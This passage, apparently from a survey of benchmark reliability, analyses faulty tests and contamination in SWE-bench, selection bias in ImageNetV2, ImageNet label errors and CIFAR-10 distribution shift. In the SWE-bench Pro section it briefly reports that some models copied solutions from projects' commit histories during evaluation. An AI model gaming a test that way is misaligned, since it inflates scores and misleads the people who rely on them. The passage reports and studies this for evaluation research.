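- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix would not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
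- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model often failed them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the rest would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. The audit also provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, since a model would tend to pass those.

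OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. Separately, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it correctly recalled when the Django project had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required.

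This is good evidence that the training data included some of the problems and their solutions, but it doesn't show how many points the models gained as a result. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had been trained on, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer test with longer tasks. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

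OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these in detail and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than OpenAI's "broken", which also includes tasks whose tests are so incomplete that a partial fix can pass.

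The top score of 80.3% is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many faults. Overly lenient tests were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting these from the total shares of faulty tasks leaves 23% to 25% with faults that mostly work against a correct solution. A model that solved everything else would score 75% to 77%, so the best model must have passed some of the tasks that OpenAI considers unfair. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or had access to the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Removing the problems from the training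 data would not prevent this kind of leakage, because it happens during the test.

### Telling leakage, faulty questions and harder questions apart

A lower score on a rebuilt test could mean that the old answers had leaked, that more of the new questions are faulty, or that the new questions are harder. Leakage should affect some models much more than others with similar scores on the old test. Models whose training data predate the old test are the most useful comparison, since they cannot have been trained on its answers. If they lose as much accuracy as newer models with similar old scores, leakage is an unlikely explanation. Correct answers to questions that nobody could answer from the information given also suggest leakage, as with GPT-5.2 and the Django parameter.

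To find faulty questions, people have to check the answers, and they have to check the old and new tests in the same way. If both tests have the same share of faulty questions, the faults lower both scores and may explain little of the difference between them. People also need to check questions that models get right, because an audit limited to failures will find the faults that make scores too low and miss most of those that make them too high. Removing the faulty questions from both tests and rescoring the models then gives a direct estimate of how much the faults contributed to the difference.

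If a drop remains among models that cannot have been trained on the answers, the new questions are probably harder, at least for models. Testing people on both sets under the same conditions can show whether the new questions are also harder for humans. Zhang and colleagues used human solution rates this way to match GSM1k to GSM8K. Without such a match, a drop on new questions is not evidence of contamination, because the new questions may be harder.

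## How noisy filtering of images made the new ImageNet test harder

Models scored almost 12 points lower on MatchedFrequency, the main version of ImageNetV2, than on the original test set, even though Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets' images on selection frequency. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues attributed most of that drop to the matching. Each selection frequency was estimated from only about ten workers' answers, and chance errors in these estimates led Recht's team to accept images that were harder to recognise than the estimates suggested.

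### Why images with the same score can differ

Engstrom and colleagues call this step statistic matching and compare it to repeating a drug trial. If the disease depends on age, the second trial needs patients of about the same ages as the first for the results to be comparable. Unlike age, an image's true selection frequency, s, is hard to measure exactly. It is the share of all potential workers who would select the image, and researchers have only an estimate, ŝ, from the few workers who judged it. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many groups of workers would equal s, but choosing images by their estimates still introduces a bias.

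The paper illustrates this with two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, and coins in pile B are fair. To find coins in pile B that match those in pile A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the ones from pile B that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will do so. These coins landed heads as often as the ones in pile A, but they are still fair and will land heads about half the time when flipped again. The mistake can't be detected from the first ten flips, because those flips were used to choose the coins.

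Bayes' rule gives the general form of the problem:

p(s | ŝ) = p(s) · p(ŝ | s) / p(ŝ).

Here p(s) is the distribution of true selection frequencies in the image's pool, and p(ŝ | s) is the probability of estimating ŝ for an image with true frequency s. Only p(s) differs between pools, so the same estimate can imply different true frequencies in different pools.

Suppose there are only two kinds of image: clear ones, which 90% of workers would select, and doubtful ones, which 60% would select. An image scores 0.8 if eight out of ten workers select it, which happens with probability 0.19 for a clear image and 0.12 for a doubtful one. If 80% of the old images are clear, an old image with a score of 0.8 is clear with probability 0.87. If only 30% of the new candidates are clear, a candidate with the same score is clear with probability 0.41. The true selection frequency averages 0.86 for the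 old images with this score and 0.72 for the candidates, so matching old images to candidates by score makes the new set harder.

The real pools probably differed in the same direction. ImageNet's makers had already thrown out candidates that too few workers selected, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr searches.

### The size of the bias in a simple model

Engstrom and colleagues work out the effect for a simplified version of the procedure. They model the true selection frequencies with beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(α, β) has a mean of α/(α + β). Frequencies in the candidate pool follow Beta(α, β) and those in the old test set follow Beta(α + 1, β), so the old images have a higher selection frequency on average. With α = β = 2, the means are 0.5 for the pool and 0.6 for the old set.

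The density of Beta(3, 2) at any s is 2s times that of Beta(2, 2). Someone who knew every true frequency could therefore match the old set's distribution exactly by accepting candidates with probability proportional to s. A candidate with s = 0.9 would be nine times as likely to be accepted as one with s = 0.1.

In practice the researcher knows only that k out of n workers selected the image, and accepts it in proportion to how much more common that result is among old images than among candidates. For n = 10, this ratio is 2(k + 2)/14. On average, k is 10s for an image with true frequency s, so the average weight is

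2(10s + 2)/14 = (10/14) · 2s + 4/14.

The first term is 10/14 of the correct weight, and the second is the same for every candidate, however bad. The new set is therefore a mixture of 10/14 the intended distribution and 4/14 the raw pool, and a candidate with s = 0.9 is less than four times as likely to be selected as one with s = 0.1. In general, the two shares are n/(n + α + β) and (α + β)/(n + α + β).

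| Workers per image | Share from the intended distribution | Share from the raw pool | Mean true selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.500 |
| 5 | 56% | 44% | 0.556 |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 0.571 |
| 40 | 91% | 9% | 0.591 |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

The average observed frequencies of the old and new images would match exactly with any number of workers. With ten, both sets would have an observed average of 0.600, although the true average for the new images is 0.571. A match between the observed averages is therefore weak evidence that the matching worked.

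The real procedure sorted images into five bins instead of accepting them with a calculated probability. Old and new images could also have differed within a bin, for example if most old images in the lowest bin were near its upper end. Engstrom and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the overall averages were so close.

### New measurements with 40 workers per image

New judgements of the images can reveal the bias. Engstrom and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 images, each with ten images from the original ImageNet, ten from ImageNetV2, 22 Flickr candidates and six control images from other classes. Forty workers judged every image without knowing which dataset it came from.

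They selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, each with an uncertainty of 0.1 points. This put the new images 4.5 points behind, whereas in the first measurement they had been ahead, 73% to 71%.

Both averages were also much higher than before, probably because the working conditions had changed. Engstrom and colleagues paid about twice as much per grid, accepted only workers with a record of good work, shuffled the images for each worker and let nobody judge the same image twice. Their grids also contained more images that showed the class. None of these changes should favour the old images over the new ones, but a sceptic could still attribute the reversal to the different set-up, so the team ran three checks on the raw judgements that Recht and colleagues had collected.

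- They repeated the matching with fewer workers per image. If noise causes part of the drop, more noise should make it larger. With ten workers, accuracy on the matched candidates was about 12 points below accuracy on the old images, and with five it was 14 points below. The difference was still shrinking at ten workers, the most that the data allowed.
- They used five judgements per image for matching and kept the others for checking. The new images appeared to match the old ones exactly, with an average selection frequency of 0.71, but the held-out judgements put them at 0.69.
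- They removed weak candidates before matching, keeping only those that at least two of four held-out workers had selected. Matching on true selection frequencies should give the same result with either pool. The images matched from the better pool had nearly the same observed frequency as those from the full pool, within 0.2 points, but model accuracy on them was about 3 points higher.

The third check is especially informative because only the quality of the pool changed, while the matching rule and the apparent selection frequency stayed the same. Together the checks are strong evidence that the bias affected ImageNetV2, but they do not measure its size. The held-out difference of two points is less than half of the 4.5 points in the new measurements. Engstrom and colleagues reply that a difference in average selection frequency is a poor guide to the effect on accuracy. If half of the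 workers carelessly selected nothing, for example, the difference would halve even though the images were the same.

They also argue that the original data would support an even larger correction than their own. Matching with ten workers reduced the accuracy gap from 20.8 points to 12.2 in those data, and about half as much in the new data, from 11.7 to 7.3. The comparison is loose because the original matching started from unfiltered Flickr candidates, while the new matching started from images that had already been through one round of matching.

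### Correcting the accuracy drop

To convert the difference in selection frequency into accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues ask how a model would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. They call the answer the selection-adjusted accuracy. Let g(s) be the model's accuracy on new images with true frequency s, and let p₁(s) be the distribution of true frequencies in the old set. The selection-adjusted accuracy is

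∫ g(s) · p₁(s) ds.

Suppose a model gets 80% of clear images right and 40% of doubtful ones, and that 60% of the new set's images are clear, compared with 80% of the old set's. The model scores 64% on the new set, and its adjusted accuracy, using the old set's mix, is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72%. If it scored 76% on the old set, its accuracy fell by 12 points. The change in mix explains 8 of those points (72 − 64), and the other 4 (76 − 72) must have another cause. Engstrom and colleagues call the 8 points the selection gap and the 4 points the bias-corrected accuracy gap.

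Nobody can observe s, even with 40 workers, so the team estimated the adjusted accuracy in three ways for well over a hundred published networks. Before any correction, the networks' accuracy dropped by 11.7 points on average.

| Method | Drop explained by selection, in points | Drop left over, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting by the 40-worker scores | 6.0 | 5.7 |
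| Reweighting with the jackknife | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Parametric model | 8.1 | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The simplest method, reweighting, treats the 40-worker scores as if they were the true frequencies. It averages the model's accuracy on the new images at each score, from 0 to 40 out of 40, weighting each score by the share of old images that have it. This requires enough images to measure accuracy at all 41 scores, and the result hardly changed when the team used only half of the images. But the method still matches images on noisy scores, so it repeats the original error in a milder form. Some clear images get low scores by chance and some doubtful ones get high scores, so accuracy looks too high at low scores and too low at high ones. Because many old images have high scores, the adjusted accuracy is probably still too low, and it did rise for every model as the number of workers increased.

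The jackknife is a standard statistical method for estimating a bias that shrinks as the sample grows. It recalculates the estimate with each worker left out in turn and compares the average of these results with the estimate from all n workers. Multiplying the difference by n − 1 gives the estimated bias, which is then subtracted from the original estimate. Here the correction was 1.1 points, because leaving out one of the 40 workers lowered the adjusted accuracy by about 0.03 points on average. The method assumes that the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n. A plot of the estimates against 1/n was nearly straight, but it curved slightly in a direction that suggests the jackknife corrects too little.

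The last method is a parametric model of the noise. It assumes that the true frequencies in each dataset follow a mixture of three beta distributions and that each worker independently selects an image with probability s, the image's true frequency. The team found the mixtures that made the observed scores most likely. They then chose the smooth curve for g(s) that best reproduced a model's accuracy at each observed score, and calculated the integral from these fits. The assumed shapes could be wrong, but the results were similar with fewer workers and with more than four times as many parameters.

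In the final estimate, selection accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70% of the drop. The evidence is strongest for the first 6 points, because estimating them requires only the new scores and no assumption about the shape of any curve. The estimate of how much selection contributed to the rest depends more on the method, though the jackknife and the parametric model give similar answers under different assumptions.

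The calculation leaves out two things that might further reduce the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers tend to select more images than others whatever they are shown, which adds noise. Workers' standards may also have changed between the original project and the replication. The old images had to satisfy both groups of workers, but the new ones had to satisfy only the later group, so the old images may be better examples of their classes in ways that a new round of judgements does not measure. Engstrom and colleagues could not estimate this effect without knowing more about how both groups had made their choices.

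### What the correction means for test reuse

The corrected scores still follow a straight line, but its slope falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. This weakens the argument against adaptive overfitting based on a slope greater than 1. It also suggests that the extra difficulty of the new images had made the original line steeper.

A slope near 1 still rules out severe overfitting that grew over time. The weakest and strongest networks in the study differ by about 22 points on the old test. At a slope of 0.92, the lower end of the interval, they would differ by about 20 points on equally difficult new images, so up to 2 of the 22 points could have come from tuning to the old test. The uncorrected slope had seemed to rule out even that much overfitting.

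The remaining 3.6 points may include some inflation that is the same for every model, as well as differences between the old and new images that selection frequency does not capture. Even if all 3.6 points came from test-set reuse, reuse would explain less than a third of the original drop, and the small gaps on MNIST and Kaggle suggest that it explains even less.

### Later work and advice for rebuilding a dataset

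*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), whose team included all four ImageNetV2 researchers, compared models with five trained people who labelled 1,000 images from each test set. Each person's scores on the two sets differed by less than a point, while models lost 5 to 8 points, even when any valid label for an image counted as correct. The human results are compatible with the claim that the new images are harder, although they seem to contradict it. Selection frequency depends on how quickly an ordinary worker recognises a class in a grid of pictures, whereas the five people had studied the 1,000 classes at length. Trained people may correctly label many images that ordinary workers pass over.

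*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study that shares three authors with ImageNetV2, uses ImageNetV2 without the correction. It cites the human result to support the view that an ideal classifier should score about the same on both sets. One of the best models tested lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points expected from its accuracy on the old set. The selection bias matters little for that 1.1-point advantage, because all the models were tested on the same images, but it matters much more for the 7.5-point drop, which Taori and colleagues treat as a failure of robustness. Engstrom and colleagues attribute an average of 8.1 points to selection, although mostly for weaker models.

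Other papers adopted the correction. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports the 3.6-point figure when it introduces ImageNetV2. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) applies the same reasoning to its own measurements of the old images. Those images had already passed a filter, so a low score in a new round is more likely due to chance than to a bad image. As a check, the study repeats its plots with fewer workers, which should make the bias larger and easier to see.

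Engstrom and colleagues mainly advise anyone rebuilding a dataset to model the whole collection process statistically, including the noise in each measurement. Their experiments also suggest two precautions. A team can keep some workers' judgements out of the matching and use them only to check the result. It can also repeat the matching with fewer workers, or with a better pool of candidates, and see whether model accuracy changes. If it does, the scores are too noisy for the match to be reliable. Hiring more workers helps, but the returns diminish quickly. In the simple model above, it takes almost 400 workers per image to bring the average true frequency within 0.001 of its target, so it will usually be cheaper to estimate the bias with fewer workers and correct the accuracy for it.

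## Label errors, images with several objects and ambiguous classes

Selection frequency, which Engstrom and colleagues used to explain most of the ImageNetV2 drop, takes into account only the labelled class and not anything else in the image. ImageNet accepts only one label per image, so a model can be marked wrong for correctly naming a different object. If this happens more often on the new images, some of the drop comes from single-label scoring.

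### Three faults in a single-label test

Some labels are wrong. One ImageNet validation image is labelled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can hardly tell apart from the viper. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, traced the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A model that recognises the sidewinder is marked wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%, and one that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes can score higher.

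Other labels are correct but incomplete. Shankar and colleagues describe an image with a groom, a bow tie and a gown in the foreground. All three are ImageNet classes, but the label is "picket fence", for the fence in the background. If an image has five valid labels, a model that picks one at random is marked correct one time in five.

Some classes also have no clear boundary between them. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) that ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". A model that recognises every laptop still has to guess which of the two labels a photo has, and it will be right about half the time unless the photos in the two classes differ in some incidental way. In other cases the photo doesn't show enough to determine the class, as when a shore could belong to a lake or to the sea.

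Label errors, images with several objects and ambiguous classes can contribute to the accuracy drop only if they are more common in the rebuilt test set, or if models have learned quirks of the original labels that the new labels lack.

### Relabelling the old test set

Beyer and colleagues collected new labels, called ReaL ("reassessed labels"), for the ImageNet validation set. Because people can't compare a photo with 1,000 classes at once, the team used models to suggest candidate labels. To choose the models, they asked five computer vision experts to label 256 images, then selected six of 19 models whose combined suggestions included 97% of the experts' labels. This left about seven candidate labels per image.

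When all six models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without further checks. For each of the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers judged whether each candidate was present, and the team combined their answers using a statistical method that estimates how often each worker is wrong. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team discarded the remaining 3,163 images because no candidate was convincing enough.

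ReaL accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of the image's labels.

| Model | Original accuracy | ReaL accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% | 6.5 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 73.3% | 80.6% | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% | 6.8 |
| NASNet-A, large | 82.6% | 87.6% | 5.0 |
| BiT-L | 87.6% | 90.5% | 3.0 |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | 90.6% | 2.2 |
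| Original labels, treated as predictions | 100% | 90.0% | – |

The two strongest networks in the table, BiT-L and Noisy Student, matched the new labels slightly more often than the original labels did. Among stronger models, gains in original accuracy also came with smaller gains in ReaL accuracy. The line relating ReaL accuracy to original accuracy had a slope of 0.86 for the weaker half of the models and 0.51 for the stronger half.

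Beyer and colleagues suspect that strong models have learned biases in how ImageNet was labelled. For each class, they calculated how often a model would match the original label if it picked at random among an image's valid labels. For "desktop computer" this is 29.9%, because most of these images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student matched the original label 71.1% of the time, and the much older VGG-16 did so 60.0% of the time. Some of this agreement may be reasonable, since someone photographing a computer will tend to put it in the middle of the picture.

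Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set again, using seven annotators they had trained. The annotators studied related classes together, consulted model suggestions, and marked the objects that stood out at first sight. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class.

Their figures also show that models reproduce wrong labels. EVA-02, the strongest network they tested, matched about 43,940 original labels, but at most 42,570 of these were correct. It must therefore have matched at least 1,370 wrong labels, a third of all those on images that do show some ImageNet class. These matches account for almost 3 points of its score, which it could lose on a new test with different mistakes. The new mistakes may be similar, however, because people confuse the same kinds of snake whenever the labeling is done.

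Estimates of the error rate vary. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) cite Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) for a rate of 6% in the validation set. They also cite 12% from *Bugs in the Data*, for which ecologists helped check 13,450 images, mostly of wild animals. In some of the classes it checked, more than 90% of the labels were wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) estimates about 20%. Much of this variation probably comes from different rules about what counts as an error.

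Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) reviewed the mistakes that top models still made. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues report that nearly half of these were valid answers missing from the answer key, although people could easily recognize about 40% of the errors as real. The TensorFlow catalogue now includes the corrections from this review, along with a set of 68 images called ImageNet-Major.

Recent benchmarks written by experts also contain errors. OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench, and Epoch AI (2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics.

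### Human accuracy on the old and new images

Shankar and colleagues relabelled images from both test sets by the same procedure. Three of the researchers reviewed the top predictions of 72 models on 20,000 old images and 20,683 images from the three versions of ImageNetV2. They judged 182,597 distinct predictions. On the old images, accepting any valid label raised a typical model's accuracy by 8.9 points.

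All five people who then took the test were team members. They practised on other validation images and wrote a guide to 431 of the classes before classifying a shuffled mix of old and new images. The table gives their accuracy and that of three networks, with any valid label counted as correct. The last two columns cover only the 590 classes of inanimate objects.

| | Old images | New images | Old images, objects only | New images, objects only |
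|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes, the best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

People found animals harder than objects. Of the ten images that all five people got wrong, nine show dogs and one shows a monkey. On objects, Person C was right more than 99% of the time on both sets, so almost every object image has an answer that a careful person can find and that the researchers accept. The best model's accuracy on objects still fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, and faulty labels and ambiguous classes can explain very little of that 5.9-point drop.

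The human scores have some weaknesses. The five people tested also judged which labels were valid, including those they had chosen themselves, although they couldn't look up their own answers and the labels they reviewed included model predictions. Three of them had seen the images and labels at least six months earlier, but the other two did just as well. With 1,000 images per set, a person's true accuracy could have fallen by two points without showing up clearly, though that would still be much less than the models lost.

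### Whether extra objects explain the drop

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that much of the accuracy drop occurs because ImageNetV2 has many more images with several valid labels than the original test set. They tested 315 networks, using the ReaL labels for the original images and the labels collected by Anzaku, Hong and colleagues for the new ones. About 16% of the original images and 48% of the new ones have more than one label in these sets.

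They compared three measures of accuracy. In top-1 accuracy, the networks lost roughly 6 to 14 points on the new images. When any valid label counted, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one. The third measure is stricter because it covers all of an image's labels. For an image with three labels, it compares those labels with the network's three highest-ranked classes. The results were averaged separately for images with one label, two labels and so on, then across these groups. On this measure, the networks lost 0 to 6 points.

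The study concludes that networks do equally well or better on the new images on average, but its results show remaining gaps of up to 11 points. The third measure is also hard to interpret. Its printed formula counts every class that a network correctly leaves out as a match, so a wrong guess on a single-label image would score 99.8% (998 of the 1,000 classes). The published scores are far lower, so the team must have calculated something else.

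The larger problem is that the two answer keys come from different procedures. For ReaL, crowd workers saw about seven suggestions per image, and only where the models disagreed. For the new images, annotators saw 20 suggestions for every image, and a more experienced annotator then reviewed 6,425 of the 10,000. The second procedure will tend to find more labels in the same picture. This inflates the difference between 16% and 48%, and it also makes the scoring more lenient on the new images, which narrows the accuracy gap. Estimates for the old set alone vary by a factor of three:

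| Labels from | Old images with several labels | New images with several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 11.0% | – |
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL), as a share of all 50,000 images | 14.9% | – |
| Shankar and colleagues, first review | 18.2% | – |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 21.6% | – |
| Shankar and colleagues, samples of 1,000 | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 33.3% | – |
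| Anzaku and colleagues | – | 47.9% |

The samples of 1,000 images are the only ones in which one team labelled both sets. In these samples, the share of images with several labels differed by 4.4 points between the two sets, with a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. A 4.4-point difference would lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points, and only if models got every single-label image right and every other image wrong. The real effect is probably much smaller. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower on images with several labels, so a 4.4-point difference in their share would lower overall accuracy by less than half a point.

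By the same calculation, the 32-point difference between the two answer keys would lower accuracy by about 3 points. The true effect could be larger, because accuracy falls further as the number of labels rises and the key for the new images lists three or more labels far more often. But models would have to do about 34 points worse on images with several labels to produce an 11-point drop.

A more lenient measure can also shrink the gap even if the old and new images contain the same number of objects. ResNet-152 made errors on 21.7% of the old images and 33.0% of the new ones. About 30% of its errors on the old images count as correct under the ReaL labels. If the same share of its errors on the new images counted as correct, the error rates would fall to 15.2% and 23.1%, and the gap would shrink from 11.3 points to 7.9. The gap would not shrink if the additional errors on the new images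 were all real mistakes. A smaller gap under lenient scoring is therefore weak evidence that extra objects caused the original gap.

Anzaku and colleagues also compared old and new images with the same number of labels, which is a better test. When any valid label counted, accuracy was similar on both sets, and slightly higher on the new one for images with two or more labels. When all the labels counted, accuracy was usually lower on the new images. They acknowledge that differences in the number of labels therefore cannot explain the whole drop. Even this comparison depends on the two answer keys, since an image with two labels in one might have four in the other.

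The team also built a synthetic dataset, PatchML, to check whether networks trained with one label per image can recognise several objects at once. They cut objects out of the old validation images and placed two, three, four, six or nine of them on a black background to remove clues from the surrounding scene. The best network scored 74.5% on the all-labels measure. Some networks with ordinary top-1 scores did very well, including one that ranked 57th in top-1 accuracy and fourth on PatchML. This is good evidence that top-1 accuracy does not measure the ability to recognise several objects at once. But PatchML contains no ImageNetV2 images, so it cannot show why accuracy fell on them.

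Wrong labels could add to the drop if they are more common in the new set. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 labels are wrong. They looked at images where two very different models gave the same answer. On the old images, this shared answer conflicted with the corrected labels 4.7% of the time. On the new images, it conflicted with the existing labels 11.2% of the time. They attributed the difference to wrong labels.

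This assumes that the models' shared answers are equally reliable on both sets, although the lower accuracy on the new images is what needs explaining. The old images also had several accepted labels and the new ones only one, so some of the 436 may have correct but incomplete labels. Even if all 436 labels were wrong, they would be a smaller share than the 12% found in the old set.

### Overlap with biased filtering

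Shankar and colleagues' labels give the best estimate of how much the drop shrinks when any valid label counts as correct, because the same procedure was used to label both test sets. With those labels, models lost 5 to 8 points, compared with the 11 to 14 that Recht and colleagues reported for top-1 accuracy. The comparison is approximate, because the models differ and Shankar and colleagues did not specify which version of ImageNetV2 they sampled. It suggests that accepting any valid label removes roughly 4 to 7 points of an average drop of nearly 12.

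Engstrom and colleagues attributed 8.1 points to noisy filtering. The two figures add up to 12 to 15 points, more than the whole drop, so some losses are probably counted in both. For example, suppose a wedding photo is labeled "bow tie". Many workers scanning a grid of 48 pictures would overlook the tie, so the image's true selection frequency is low. A model that answers "gown" is marked wrong. If noisy filtering lets more such photos into the new set, accuracy falls. Correcting for selection frequency gives these photos less weight, and accepting "gown" counts that answer as correct, so either correction removes the same part of the drop.

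Images with a low selection frequency only partly overlap with images that have several valid labels. A blurred photo of a single dog may have a low selection frequency although it has only one valid label. A photo of a tidy desk may have six valid labels and still have a high selection frequency, because nearly every worker would agree that it shows a desk.

Researchers could separate the two effects by applying both corrections to the same models and images. They would relabel both test sets by one procedure, count any valid label as correct, and weight the new images to match the old set's true selection frequencies. If accepting any valid label still reduced the accuracy drop after the weighting, that reduction would be due to incomplete labels alone. Any drop that remained after both corrections would need another explanation.

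## Whether the new images are harder or only different from the training data

Noisy filtering and incomplete labels explain much of the drop on ImageNet. Neither obviously explains the drop on CIFAR-10, where two researchers chose the new images themselves and found the labels correct even on images that every model got wrong. Recht and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 drop to a distribution gap. The new images may be harder, in which case any model should do worse on them, or they may only be different from the CIFAR-10 training images, in which case a model trained on other images should do equally well on the old and new sets.

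A photo of a plane so blurred that its wings and tail disappear is hard for any model. A sharp photo of a seaplane on the water is hard mainly for a model that associates water with ships, because nearly all the water in its training images had ships on it. Water is then a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. It also predicts the label in the old test images, since they come from the same collection. If the new set had more seaplanes, models trained on CIFAR-10 would lose accuracy, while a model trained on many seaplane photos would not.

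The most direct test is therefore to take a model that never trained on CIFAR-10 and measure its accuracy on the old and new images. If the new images are only different from the training data, its accuracy should be the same on both sets. If they are only harder, its accuracy should drop about as much as that of a model trained on CIFAR-10 with the same accuracy on the old images. A smaller drop would suggest that both explanations are partly right.

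### Adding new images to the training data

Another test is to train on some of the new images and see whether accuracy recovers. Recht and colleagues added 1,010 of them to the 50,000 original training images, retrained a VGG network and tested it on the other 1,011. With two random splits, it scored 85.06% and 85.36%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. The extra training recovered almost none of the roughly 8 points the network had lost on the new set.

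In 2018, the team took this as evidence that there was no large shift between the two sets. In 2019, they added a second possibility, that the network could not learn the new distribution.

The test could only have detected a large effect. The new images made up 2% of the training data, and the gains amount to between two and five more correct answers. With 1,011 test images, the 95% interval at this accuracy is about ±2 points, so a real gain of about 2 points could have gone unnoticed. A network that has learned from thousands of photos to associate water with ships may not unlearn this from about a hundred new photos of planes. The result still makes a simple, easily learned difference between the old and new images unlikely, as does the near-chance accuracy of the networks Recht's team trained to tell them apart.

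### Human accuracy on the hardest images

If the new images were harder in every sense, people should also do worse on them. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label, in random order, the images that the fewest models got right: 500 from the old set and 115 from the new one, about 5% of each. The students averaged 77.2% on the old images and 78.0% on the new ones. Four did better on the old images and five on the new ones.

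The team calls this a preliminary study. With only 115 new images, each student's score is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Averaging over nine students does not remove the error from which images happened to be chosen, because all nine saw the same ones.

The sample also leaves out many of the new images that the networks misclassify. The VGG network, with 85.3% accuracy, makes about 297 errors on the 2,021 new images, and at most 115 of these can be in the sample. It misclassifies only 6.4% of the old images, so the hardest 5% could include most of those errors. Much of the drop therefore comes from images that the students never labelled. ImageNet provides better evidence of human robustness, because the five trained people tested by Shankar and colleagues lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on its new images.

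Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal difficulty either, since people may take longer over an image and still get it right. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* measures difficulty by how long people must see an image before they can classify it, which ranges from 17 milliseconds to several seconds. The study collected 133,588 judgements on ImageNet and ObjectNet, another set of object photographs, and found that models tended to be less accurate on the images that took people longer. Measuring viewing time for the old and new CIFAR-10 images would be a fairer way to compare their difficulty than measuring accuracy.

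### A second rebuild and a score for each image

*Harder or Different?* (Lu, Nott and colleagues, 2020) introduced a second rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2. Models lose about as much accuracy on it as on the first, CIFAR-10.1, although only one person, Ludwig Schmidt, worked on both. This makes it less likely that the drop on CIFAR-10.1 came from how one team chose its images.

To find out which images cause the loss, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, gave every image a confusion score. They trained a group of ResNets on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training images. After each epoch, which is one pass through the training data, they averaged the networks' predicted probabilities for an image x and calculated the entropy of the result:

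s_t(x) = −Σ_j p_t^j(x) log p_t^j(x).

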